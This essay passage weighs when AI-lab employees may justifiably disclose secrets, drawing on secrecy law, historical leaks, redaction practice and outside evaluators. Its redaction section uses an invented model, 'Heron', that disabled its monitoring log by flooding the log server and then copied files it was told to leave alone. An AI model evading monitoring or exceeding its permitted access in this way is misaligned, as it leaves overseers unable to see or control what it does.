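A calculation shows when leaking a single fact matters most. Suppose a foreign lab needs *n* facts to reproduce a method and has a probability *p* of learning each one without the leak. If an employee reveals one, the chance that the lab gets all *n* rises from *p*ⁿ to *p*ⁿ⁻¹. The results for five facts are as follows.

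| Chance of learning each fact without the leak | Chance of the full set, no leak | Chance of the full set, one fact leaked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.1 points |
| 80% | 32.8% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 95% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 4.1 points |

The increase never exceeds 8.2 percentage points, because an adversary that knows little still lacks the other facts, and one that knows nearly everything would probably have found the last fact anyway. But the calculation assumes that all the facts are equally hard to get. Suppose the adversary has an 80% chance of learning each of the other four but only a 10% chance of learning the one that leaks. The leak then raises its chance of having all five from 4% to 41%. So the mosaic argument is strongest against revealing facts that are unusual and hard to discover, and a technical employee can often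 recognise these.

The mosaic argument can't justify silence about everything, because it would also rule out the labs' job advertisements and safety reports. Any fact in them might complete somebody's picture, but labs publish them because they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. The legal scholar David Pozen, who studied how US agencies used the mosaic argument to refuse requests for documents, objected that it is nearly impossible for a court to disprove. An agency can always say that the judge cannot see the crucial connection.

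An insider also cannot tell how a fact might combine with what defenders already know. A regulator with two reports of odd behaviour by a model, for example, may need a third to recognise the pattern. The mosaic argument is therefore a good reason to consult someone who knows more before speaking, but it does little to justify telling nobody.

### Elected officials should decide

Even an employee who judges the danger correctly may have no right to act on that judgement. In a democracy, voters elect, and can remove, the officials who decide what the state keeps secret, but they did not elect the employee. If every engineer could overrule those officials, the one most willing to disclose would set the country's secrecy policy.

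Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, takes this argument seriously and still defends some leaks. State secrecy is vital for security but can also hide wrongdoing, according to Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks*. Lawmakers and judges are supposed to prevent this, but they lack the information to judge how much harm a disclosure would do, so they often defer to the executive. Posner, in *Rahul Sagars Secret Leaks*, notes that Sagar approves of judges' deference, since they have said repeatedly that they lack the training to second-guess soldiers and spies. That leaves unauthorised disclosure as the main way for the public to learn of abuses. The secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood lists Sagar's conditions for a justified leak in a review of the book, Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*:

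1. The leak reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
3. It does not threaten public safety out of proportion to its value.
4. It is as limited in scope and scale as possible.
5. The leaker acts openly, although gross wrongdoing can justify anonymity.

Sagar calls his conclusion "bitter medicine". He expects leaks to damage public debate because citizens cannot tell which ones are reliable and officials respond with their own leaks. Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust leakers. The CIA's review, *Secrets and Leaks*, stressed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a disclosure serves the country. In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), the press critic Jack Shafer argued that Sagar was too restrictive and overestimated the damage leaks cause.

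The philosopher Candice Delmas calls government whistleblowing "political vigilantism", because the leaker takes over a decision that a democratic state has given to others. But she thinks it can be justified when the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. Leaks about lawful policies can meet that test, so her account covers more cases than Sagar's. This matters for AI because risky decisions about it often break no law.

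Both philosophers are writing about state secrets. At a lab, executives whom the public did not choose and cannot dismiss decide what is confidential. Sagar requires a leak to expose an abuse of public authority because official secrecy deserves some respect until officials abuse it. That requirement fits labs badly, since a company's secrecy has no such democratic standing. An employee still owes the company some duties, and the conditions about evidence, safety and scope apply just as much.

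In her 1982 book *Secrets*, Bok distrusted secrecy most when powerful people control it, because it shields them from criticism, so their mistakes last longer and their reasoning gets worse. They may come to believe that whatever embarrasses them also endangers the country. She therefore thought powerful institutions should have to justify their secrets. By that standard, a lab that invokes national security must show why that concern applies to the particular fact it is withholding.

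The government has left most decisions about lab secrets to the labs. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When an executive tells an employee to leave such matters to elected officials, the decision therefore usually stays with the executive.

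Cryptography is the exception. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, although VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the government that it should decide "who sees what when". Such a request comes from officials who answer to an elected president, so it deserves more weight than a company's own label. But it is not a law. Voters also cannot judge a policy they don't know about, and the pauses became public only because people talked to reporters.

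### What changes when the law protects a secret

Most lab secrets are only commercially confidential, but more serious laws can apply. The table summarises the main US rules.

| Legal status | When it applies | What an employee risks by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The information is valuable because it is secret, and the lab protects it | Dismissal and a lawsuit; up to 10 years in prison for taking it for someone else's economic benefit, knowing the theft will injure the owner |
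| Economic espionage | Someone takes or passes on a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agent | Up to 15 years in prison |
| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce Department has put the technology on its control list | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| Classified information | An authorised official has classified information that the government owns, produced or controls | Loss of clearance, and up to 10 years in prison for each offence under the main section of the Espionage Act |

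Trade-secret law permits some warnings. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, or reporting a danger when no violation is suspected.

Prosecutors have used the economic-espionage law against people who took secrets for foreign businesses and governments. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while working with companies in China. A whistleblower who wants to warn the public has a very different purpose, but a prosecutor can rely on what the whistleblower knew the disclosure would do as well as what they intended. Publishing a valuable training method is therefore legally riskier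 than describing what managers did.

Export controls can apply to people who never send anything abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China. Published technology is generally exempt, but an employee could not safely assume that the exemption covers their own unauthorised post. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

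An employee's legal position changes most when the information is classified. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, and courts have not let leakers argue that the public needed to know. People with security clearances have protected ways to report wrongdoing, such as going to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but the protection does not cover going to a newspaper. However, the government cannot ordinarily classify research that a private company does for itself. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

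AI cryptography could move closer to that exception. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, although it is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. They would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and ultimately failed. A researcher who accepted a clearance would probably have to accept limits on what they could publish, perhaps for life.

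### Past predictions of harm

Officials have often predicted disaster from a disclosure, and some of those predictions are old enough to check. In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret 47-part history of the Vietnam War. Erwin Griswold, the government's top lawyer before the Supreme Court, filed a sealed brief identifying 11 items that the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, calls "drop-dead secrets". The archive later checked his claims one by one and found that the first concerned four volumes about peace negotiations, which Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the history, had held back from the newspapers.

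The government made its gravest claim in a closed session with an appeals judge. According to Ben Bagdikian, then an editor at The Washington Post, who was there and describes the session in *The Cynicism of Secrecy*, a government lawyer produced pages whose publication would supposedly leave the United States dangerously vulnerable to Soviet attack, and the NSA supported him with an affidavit. The Post's Pentagon correspondent, George Wilson, recognised the material and found it in a published Senate hearing. An account of the same session in Nieman Reports observes that many documents stamped secret are already public without the secret-keepers knowing.

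The Supreme Court let the newspapers publish. Ben Bradlee, the Post's editor at the time, later told the Academy of Achievement that he and his colleagues had known more about classification than many of the government's witnesses. Eighteen years after the ruling, Griswold wrote in the Post that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He concluded that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. But he made an exception for details of weapons systems, and accepted that secrecy could be justified for a short time while officials were making plans or negotiating. Some lab secrets, such as a working cyberattack, are much more like weapons details than like a history of the Vietnam War.

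In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The government got a court order blocking publication. The judge feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation". Six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

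No public evidence shows that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. That is weak evidence about AI secrets, because a state that knows the bomb's design still needs scarce materials, a fission bomb to set off the fusion, and usually years of testing. Stolen hacking tools require no scarce materials, and the Shadow Brokers' leak did enormous damage within weeks because the tools already worked and many computers were still unprotected.

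Revealing a source of intelligence can also do lasting damage. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to a code that Britain could not break. Baldwin was an elected leader using his official authority, so leaving disclosure decisions to elected leaders does not guarantee that important secrets will be protected. Gabriel Schoenfeld, a supporter of secrecy, cites more recent leaks in an essay for the Hudson Institute (2010), including disclosures about the NSA's surveillance of al-Qaeda and the US government's monitoring of terrorist finances.

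Official reviews of the largest modern leaks found mixed evidence of harm. In 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The highest-ranking US military officer said WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. A Pentagon task force later found that the Iraq reports would have no direct personal impact on US leaders there and that the Afghan reports would have no significant strategic impact, but it also warned of possible serious damage to informants and Afghan civilians. The general who led the review testified at Manning's sentencing that he knew of nobody the Taliban had killed for being named in the leaked reports.

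Reviews of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks were harsher. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the extent of the compromised knowledge "staggering", and a House committee said in 2016 that Snowden had done tremendous damage. It added that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Both reviews covered everything he had taken, far more than newspapers published, and their public versions left out most of the evidence.

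Snowden's best-known revelation, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, looks much more defensible. A federal privacy board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that it had been illegal. Aftergood thought Snowden met most of Sagar's conditions, but said the threat to public safety was disputed and perhaps unknowable. If Snowden had taken only the documents about phone records, the government would have had a much weaker case that he had caused harm.

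A lack of public evidence does not prove that a leak was harmless, because an agency that loses an informant or an intercepted channel may be unable to say so without revealing more. But officials also have strong reasons to publicise harm, since doing so helps them convict leakers and deter others. After Manning's leak, they could present evidence of harm at trial, including in closed session. Hidden harm becomes unlikely when decades pass and even the government's own lawyer sees no damage, as happened with the Pentagon Papers.

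### Is the security claim a pretext?

An employee who hears that national security requires silence can test the claim by asking which fact must stay secret, who could use it, what they could then do, and why they could not do it already. The labs' case for withholding their cryptographic methods is specific enough to pass this test, but "It would help China" is not. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification set a similar rule for the government, requiring an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A manager may have an honest reason for being vague, such as the employee's lack of a clearance, but then someone with a clearance should be able to give the details to another person who has one.

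If managers would object just as strongly to a disclosure with the dangerous detail removed, they are probably worried about embarrassment. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Conjecture made a similar distinction in its own rules, which cover discoveries that could speed up AI development and expressly exclude risks to the company's reputation. If a lab's confidentiality policy makes no such distinction, its managers can easily confuse embarrassing information with dangerous information.

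This test is less clear-cut when applied to the exact dates of the discoveries, which the labs withheld in December 2026 along with their methods. The dates might help an adversary guess which model was responsible and how much computing power it had used, so security may be one reason for withholding them. They would also show how long the companies and the government had waited before warning everyone else. Concealing that delay may have been another reason, though not a security one. VandeHei says the private discussions had been going on since the summer.

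The last check on a claim of harm is whether readers with a clearance and no stake in the outcome agree with it, and they often don't. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012 a US government appeals panel completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. People probably appealed the most doubtful decisions, so the figures don't mean that two-thirds of all secrets are unjustified. But they show that officials with full access, working for the same government, can read the same document and reject the claim of harm.

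Anyone who reviews a claim that disclosure would cause harm needs to be independent of whoever it would embarrass, which can rule out an agency as well as a lab. The NSA knows more about code-breaking than almost anyone, but it is a poor judge of whether it waited too long to warn the public. Two official notices on December 2 differed in tone. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both notices can be right, since a serious flaw may take years to exploit widely. If independent reviewers with full access disagree about a claim of harm, the claim is probably more than a pretext, though it may still be wrong.

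## Can a warning leave out the dangerous details?

The argument for silence fails if employees can cut the dangerous part of a warning and still persuade people to act. They can often do this when the warning is about managers' conduct. But careless redaction can leave in dangerous details, or remove so much that nobody believes the rest.

### How to redact a warning

1. Write the claim in a sentence or two, without the evidence. An example is "Managers gave staff a model that they knew could switch off its own monitoring."
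2. List the people who could act on the claim and what each of them needs. The lab's engineers need enough to reproduce the fault. A regulator needs to know which records to demand and who can explain them. The public needs to know what happened, how serious it was and who was responsible.
3. Remove whatever would help a capable reader do harm, imagining a rival's best engineer or a skilled burglar. If one audience needs a dangerous detail, put it in a separate document for that audience alone.
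4. Ask an independent expert what a reader could still infer.

The expert is useful because the employee knows the secret and so cannot easily judge what a stranger would guess. The employee can hand over only the redacted text, without revealing the secret, and ask for a best guess at what is missing. If the guess is right, the text gives too much away. A wrong guess is only mildly reassuring, because a warning that makes the news will have many expert readers. If 100 readers each have an independent 2% chance of working out the missing detail, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

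Showing the text to an expert is a disclosure, so the expert should be someone the employee may lawfully tell, such as an authorised colleague or a specialist working for the employee's lawyer. A commercial chatbot is a bad substitute because the company that runs it may be the employer or a rival.

Besides deleting a detail, people can make it safe by stating it less precisely or disclosing it later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish normalised figures instead of exactly how they divide their computing power. They also suggest telling auditors at once how an internal model is related to released ones, and telling the public after a short delay. An employee can similarly replace a number with a rough ratio, or wait until the lab has fixed a flaw before describing it.

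Any details the employee deletes must be gone from the file itself. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over the sensitive passages, and reporters were able to copy the text underneath.

### One warning at three levels of detail

The lab, the model and the events in this example are invented.

| Version | Text of the warning |
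|---|---|
| Full | In 14 of 200 test runs from March 2 to 9, our unreleased model Heron stopped the log we use to monitor it. It flooded the log server with harmless entries until the server dropped new ones, then copied files that its instructions put off limits. I attach the commands. The head of deployment saw the results on March 10 and approved Heron for all staff on March 12. Nobody has fixed the server. |
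| Redacted | In 14 of 200 test runs in early March, an unreleased model stopped the log that the lab uses to monitor it, then copied files that its instructions put off limits. The head of deployment saw the results on March 10 and approved the model for all staff two days later. The fault is still there, so I have left out how the model did it. |
| Vague | The lab is using a powerful model that it cannot properly monitor, and managers have ignored the warnings. |

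Only the lab's security team needs the full version of the warning. Until the server is fixed, an intruder or another model could read about the trick and copy it.

The redacted version leaves out the trick, the commands and the model's name. It keeps the number of runs, the dates and the decision, which would not help anyone attack the lab. A journalist can ask the company about these facts, and a regulator can check them against company records. Readers learn from the last sentence what kind of detail is missing and why.

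The vague version gives the public almost no extra protection, and a spokesperson can truthfully reply that the lab monitors all its models. A nervous employee can easily make the mistake of treating every specific fact as dangerous. It may still make sense to blur the dates or the count, since they could show the lab who wrote the warning. But that protects the employee, not the public, and the employee should weigh it separately.

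### What redaction cannot remove

Even if a warning leaves out how something was done, readers still learn that it can be done. In the Heron case this hardly matters, because rivals learn only that a model got past one lab's log. But if the warning is that a model can break into hospital networks, readers will learn that such a model exists however the warning is worded. The Astra report had the same problem, because the alarming fact was that OpenAI had used a particular technique.

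Readers can also recover missing details by combining versions that leave out different parts. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told Congress in 2010 about a White House email that one official had reviewed twice. The official had blacked out the middle of one copy and the top and bottom of the other, so the two copies together showed the whole text. An employee who prepares several versions should cut the same dangerous details from every one that might become public, and check that later interviews don't reveal them.

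Leaving out the details still makes a warning less credible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has done something like this. If a detailed warning with documents is 18 times as likely to appear when the charge is true as when it is false, reading it should raise that chance to 67%. If a vague warning is only three times as likely to appear when the charge is true, it should raise the chance to 25%, which may be too low for an official to open an investigation.

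If the lab denies the warning, the employee will feel pressure to reveal more. Deciding in advance which further facts are safe to release helps, because someone who has just been publicly called a liar will judge this badly.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous discovery while withholding the details failed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions but not the methods and data that would let others repeat the work.

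The board still wanted some people to have the details. Flu scientists hoped to look for the same mutations in wild viruses, so the US government tried to design a way to send the missing parts to people with a legitimate need. It never found a workable one. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, then rely on all of them to keep the secret. Withholding the details might also have brought them under export controls. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They doubted that anyone could set up a system of restricted access quickly.

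In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the meeting had been biased towards finding a way out of the dispute. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board had advised redaction. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave that advice.

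Most warnings about AI labs are easier to redact than the H5N1 research was. Flu scientists all over the world could use the dangerous details of that research, whereas perhaps a dozen engineers need to know how Heron stopped its log. But if a lab's model worked out how to make a virus spread more easily, a warning about it would be as hard to redact, because vaccine developers might need the finding itself. The US government tried for months to build a secure way to share such details and failed, so an employee could not expect to improvise one.

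### Zatko's disclosures about Twitter

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, gave different recipients different amounts of detail. In July 2022 he sent an 84-page complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Congressional committees received a redacted version. He said that far too many employees could get into Twitter's central systems and that about half of its servers ran outdated software. He also alleged that the Indian government had forced Twitter to employ one of the government's agents. According to the complaint, the supporting information had gone to the Justice Department's national security division and the Senate intelligence committee.

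The Washington Post and CNN published the story in August. The Post got the document from a senior congressional aide, so the version for Congress reached the public within weeks. Anyone who sends a redacted document to several offices should expect it to become public and make it safe for anyone to read. Zatko's redacted version seems to have been safe enough, as no public evidence shows that it helped anyone break into Twitter.

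But the public could not verify the allegation about India. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, told staff that the complaint was a false narrative full of inconsistencies, and outsiders could only judge whether the charge was plausible. Two weeks before the story appeared, a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. In September, Zatko told a Senate committee under oath that the FBI had warned the company about a Chinese agent on its payroll. The conviction and the testimony made it easier to believe that Twitter had employed a foreign agent, but neither was evidence about India.

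### California's rules for redacted documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates how AI labs redact their safety documents. It requires developers of frontier models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them remove what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

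An employee who leaves dangerous details out of a warning can say so and give the reason, for example by writing "I have left out how the model did it" and explaining why. Keeping the evidence for those details is harder, because taking the lab's files home may be illegal. It is safer to note which records exist and where the lab keeps them, so that an investigator can demand them later.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, but its redaction rules were written for companies and suit them. A lab may cut a passage to protect a trade secret, even if publishing it would harm nobody outside the lab. The law does not require an independent person to check the cuts before publication. A separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a redaction that left a false impression, but someone would first have to find out what was missing.

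### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's redactions are justified if they are allowed to read both the full and redacted versions of a report. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it again read the original and judged, among other things, how much Anthropic had cut and whether its stated reasons were good.

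The labs set the terms of such reviews, and Anthropic changed its terms in late 2026. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun embedding a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff have this access, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive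 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because if a lab releases a model in the meantime, the evaluator's warning comes too late to affect the release decision.

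### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave its conclusion about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research but left out most of its best evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

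Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began two months before the October announcement. METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny notes that the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

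METR had been in a much better position that spring, when its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That report assessed the risk of AI agents operating without their developers' permission. The November report was about the speed of research, and the best evidence of how fast a lab is improving is often information its rivals want.

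Anthropic redacted its methods from the report but disclosed that it was speeding up. If any part of the report makes competitors race harder, it is probably the headline, "around twice the rate". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress, though he had expected it already. Anthropic evidently accepted the risk of intensifying the race, or thought its rivals already knew it was speeding up.

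### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

Readers can partly check METR's conclusion against the evidence it published. On Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration, but readers who accept "about twice" are relying partly on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the evidence it could not publish strengthened the case.

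That judgement deserves some trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the labs let it use their models for free. METR also disclosed facts that count against it. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Because METR depends on a company's permission, it can investigate only what the company continues to allow.

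Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the findings. Its agreement counts for less because the company was about to go public, and fast progress appeals to investors.

Anthropic's August risk report is a reason for more caution. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) draws this comparison from METR's account and adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Telling the public how close the estimate was to two would not have given rivals a method to copy.

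The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. METR read the private version before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

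Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She wrote that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a lab has chosen for its leniency. Cotra accepted that redactions would make full transparency impossible. METR's November report fell well short of her ideal on the evidence that mattered most.

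When the evidence can't be published, a second person who examines it independently can restore much of the lost credibility. In the earlier example, a vague warning raised a reader's belief from 10% to 25%. Suppose an expert who would confirm 90% of true charges and 15% of false ones then examines the evidence. If the expert confirms this charge, the reader's belief should rise to 67%, as high as if the documents had been public. This result holds only if the expert forms a separate opinion, because a reviewer who merely repeats the first evaluator's conclusion adds nothing.

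A British parliamentary committee asked to be such a reader in November, when its chair requested the full METR report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the argument against publishing the material did not apply to showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne was right, because Anthropic's reason applies to what rivals might read. Anthropic needs a further reason to refuse a confidential copy, such as a fear that the committee would leak it.

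A lab could also make changes to its withheld evidence detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. A court or committee that later obtained the evidence could recalculate the code and confirm that it had the original. Publishing the code would cost the lab nothing and reveal none of the contents, but it would not show that the evidence was any good.

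### Asking an expert without revealing the secret

An employee may not know whether there is anything to warn about. The whistleblower-support group AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people in this position. An insider sends a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information. AIWI helps word the question, finds independent experts who can answer it, and passes back their opinions.

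The employee in the Heron case might ask, "If an AI agent can stop the log that records its actions, is it reasonable to let staff use the agent before anyone repairs the log?" The question doesn't identify a lab, model or method, but an expert in AI security could still give a useful answer. If several experts replied that the log was one of five safeguards and the other four would be enough, the employee might have nothing to report.

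Asking an expert a question that leaves out the dangerous details works less well if the worry is about a new training method, since a question precise enough to answer may describe the method. A general question can also get a confident answer to the wrong problem. For example, the expert may assume that the other safeguards are working, and the employee may not think to mention that they aren't.

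Another difficulty is that one worker often has only part of the evidence. The nonprofit Psst.org addresses this with a digital safe where technology workers can deposit what they know. Its lawyers look for other deposits about the same problem, so that two people who each saw part of what happened can support each other's accounts. That support may make up for the technical details that neither should publish.

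### The October 2026 firings at OpenAI

Removing sensitive details does not protect an employee if the company disagrees about what is sensitive, or about who may share the rest. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people. Its spokesperson said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg the three had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models.

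OpenAI also told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research. It said its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. But Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that the company did not indicate what kind of information had been shared.

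The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They said the company's messages about their dismissal had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting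 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this on October 9, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It again gave no specific reason beyond a breach of trust.

Neither side's public account settles what the three shared, whether they all shared it with the same group, or whether the recipients had promised to keep it secret. It is also unclear whether the three had asked for permission and whether anyone outside OpenAI misused the information. Without seeing the materials, nobody can judge whether Balesni removed enough detail.

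Both accounts could be largely true. Balesni may have cut everything that could help an attacker and still have broken a rule that he get someone else's approval. OpenAI may also consider a detail sensitive because it is valuable to competitors, while a safety researcher considers it essential to the subject. The Astra report had raised the same conflict a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to be nervous about such details.

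OpenAI could have made its accusation more specific without revealing the contents of the material. It could have said whether the material concerned training methods, security or something else, and whether the recipient was bound to secrecy. Because it did not, the remaining staff cannot tell what they must avoid, and the cautious ones may tell evaluators less than the company would allow.

An employee who prepares material for an evaluator can reduce this risk by getting written approval for the redacted version from someone authorized to give it. If managers refuse to approve even the redacted version, the employee can report the refusal to the board without disclosing anything technical.

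## Does telling only the government avoid the harm?

Some warnings persuade nobody without their dangerous details, which a confidential disclosure can include. In the Heron case, a regulator could receive the commands the model used to stop its log, ask an expert to repeat the test and press the lab to repair the server. Rivals and thieves would learn nothing. If officials could be relied on to do this, the argument for silence would fail at its fifth premise.

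Confidential reports have worked in other industries. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former Theranos laboratory worker, wrote to the federal agency that inspects medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived that month, and the following January the agency told Theranos it was putting patients in immediate danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. It pays only for tips that lead to penalties of more than $1 million. But both agencies had detailed rules to enforce and staff who knew the business, and an employee of a frontier lab can't count on either.

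### Which reports the law protects now

An employee who goes to the government needs immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over the disclosure, as well as protection from retaliation by the lab, such as firing or demotion. Many laws provide only one of these.

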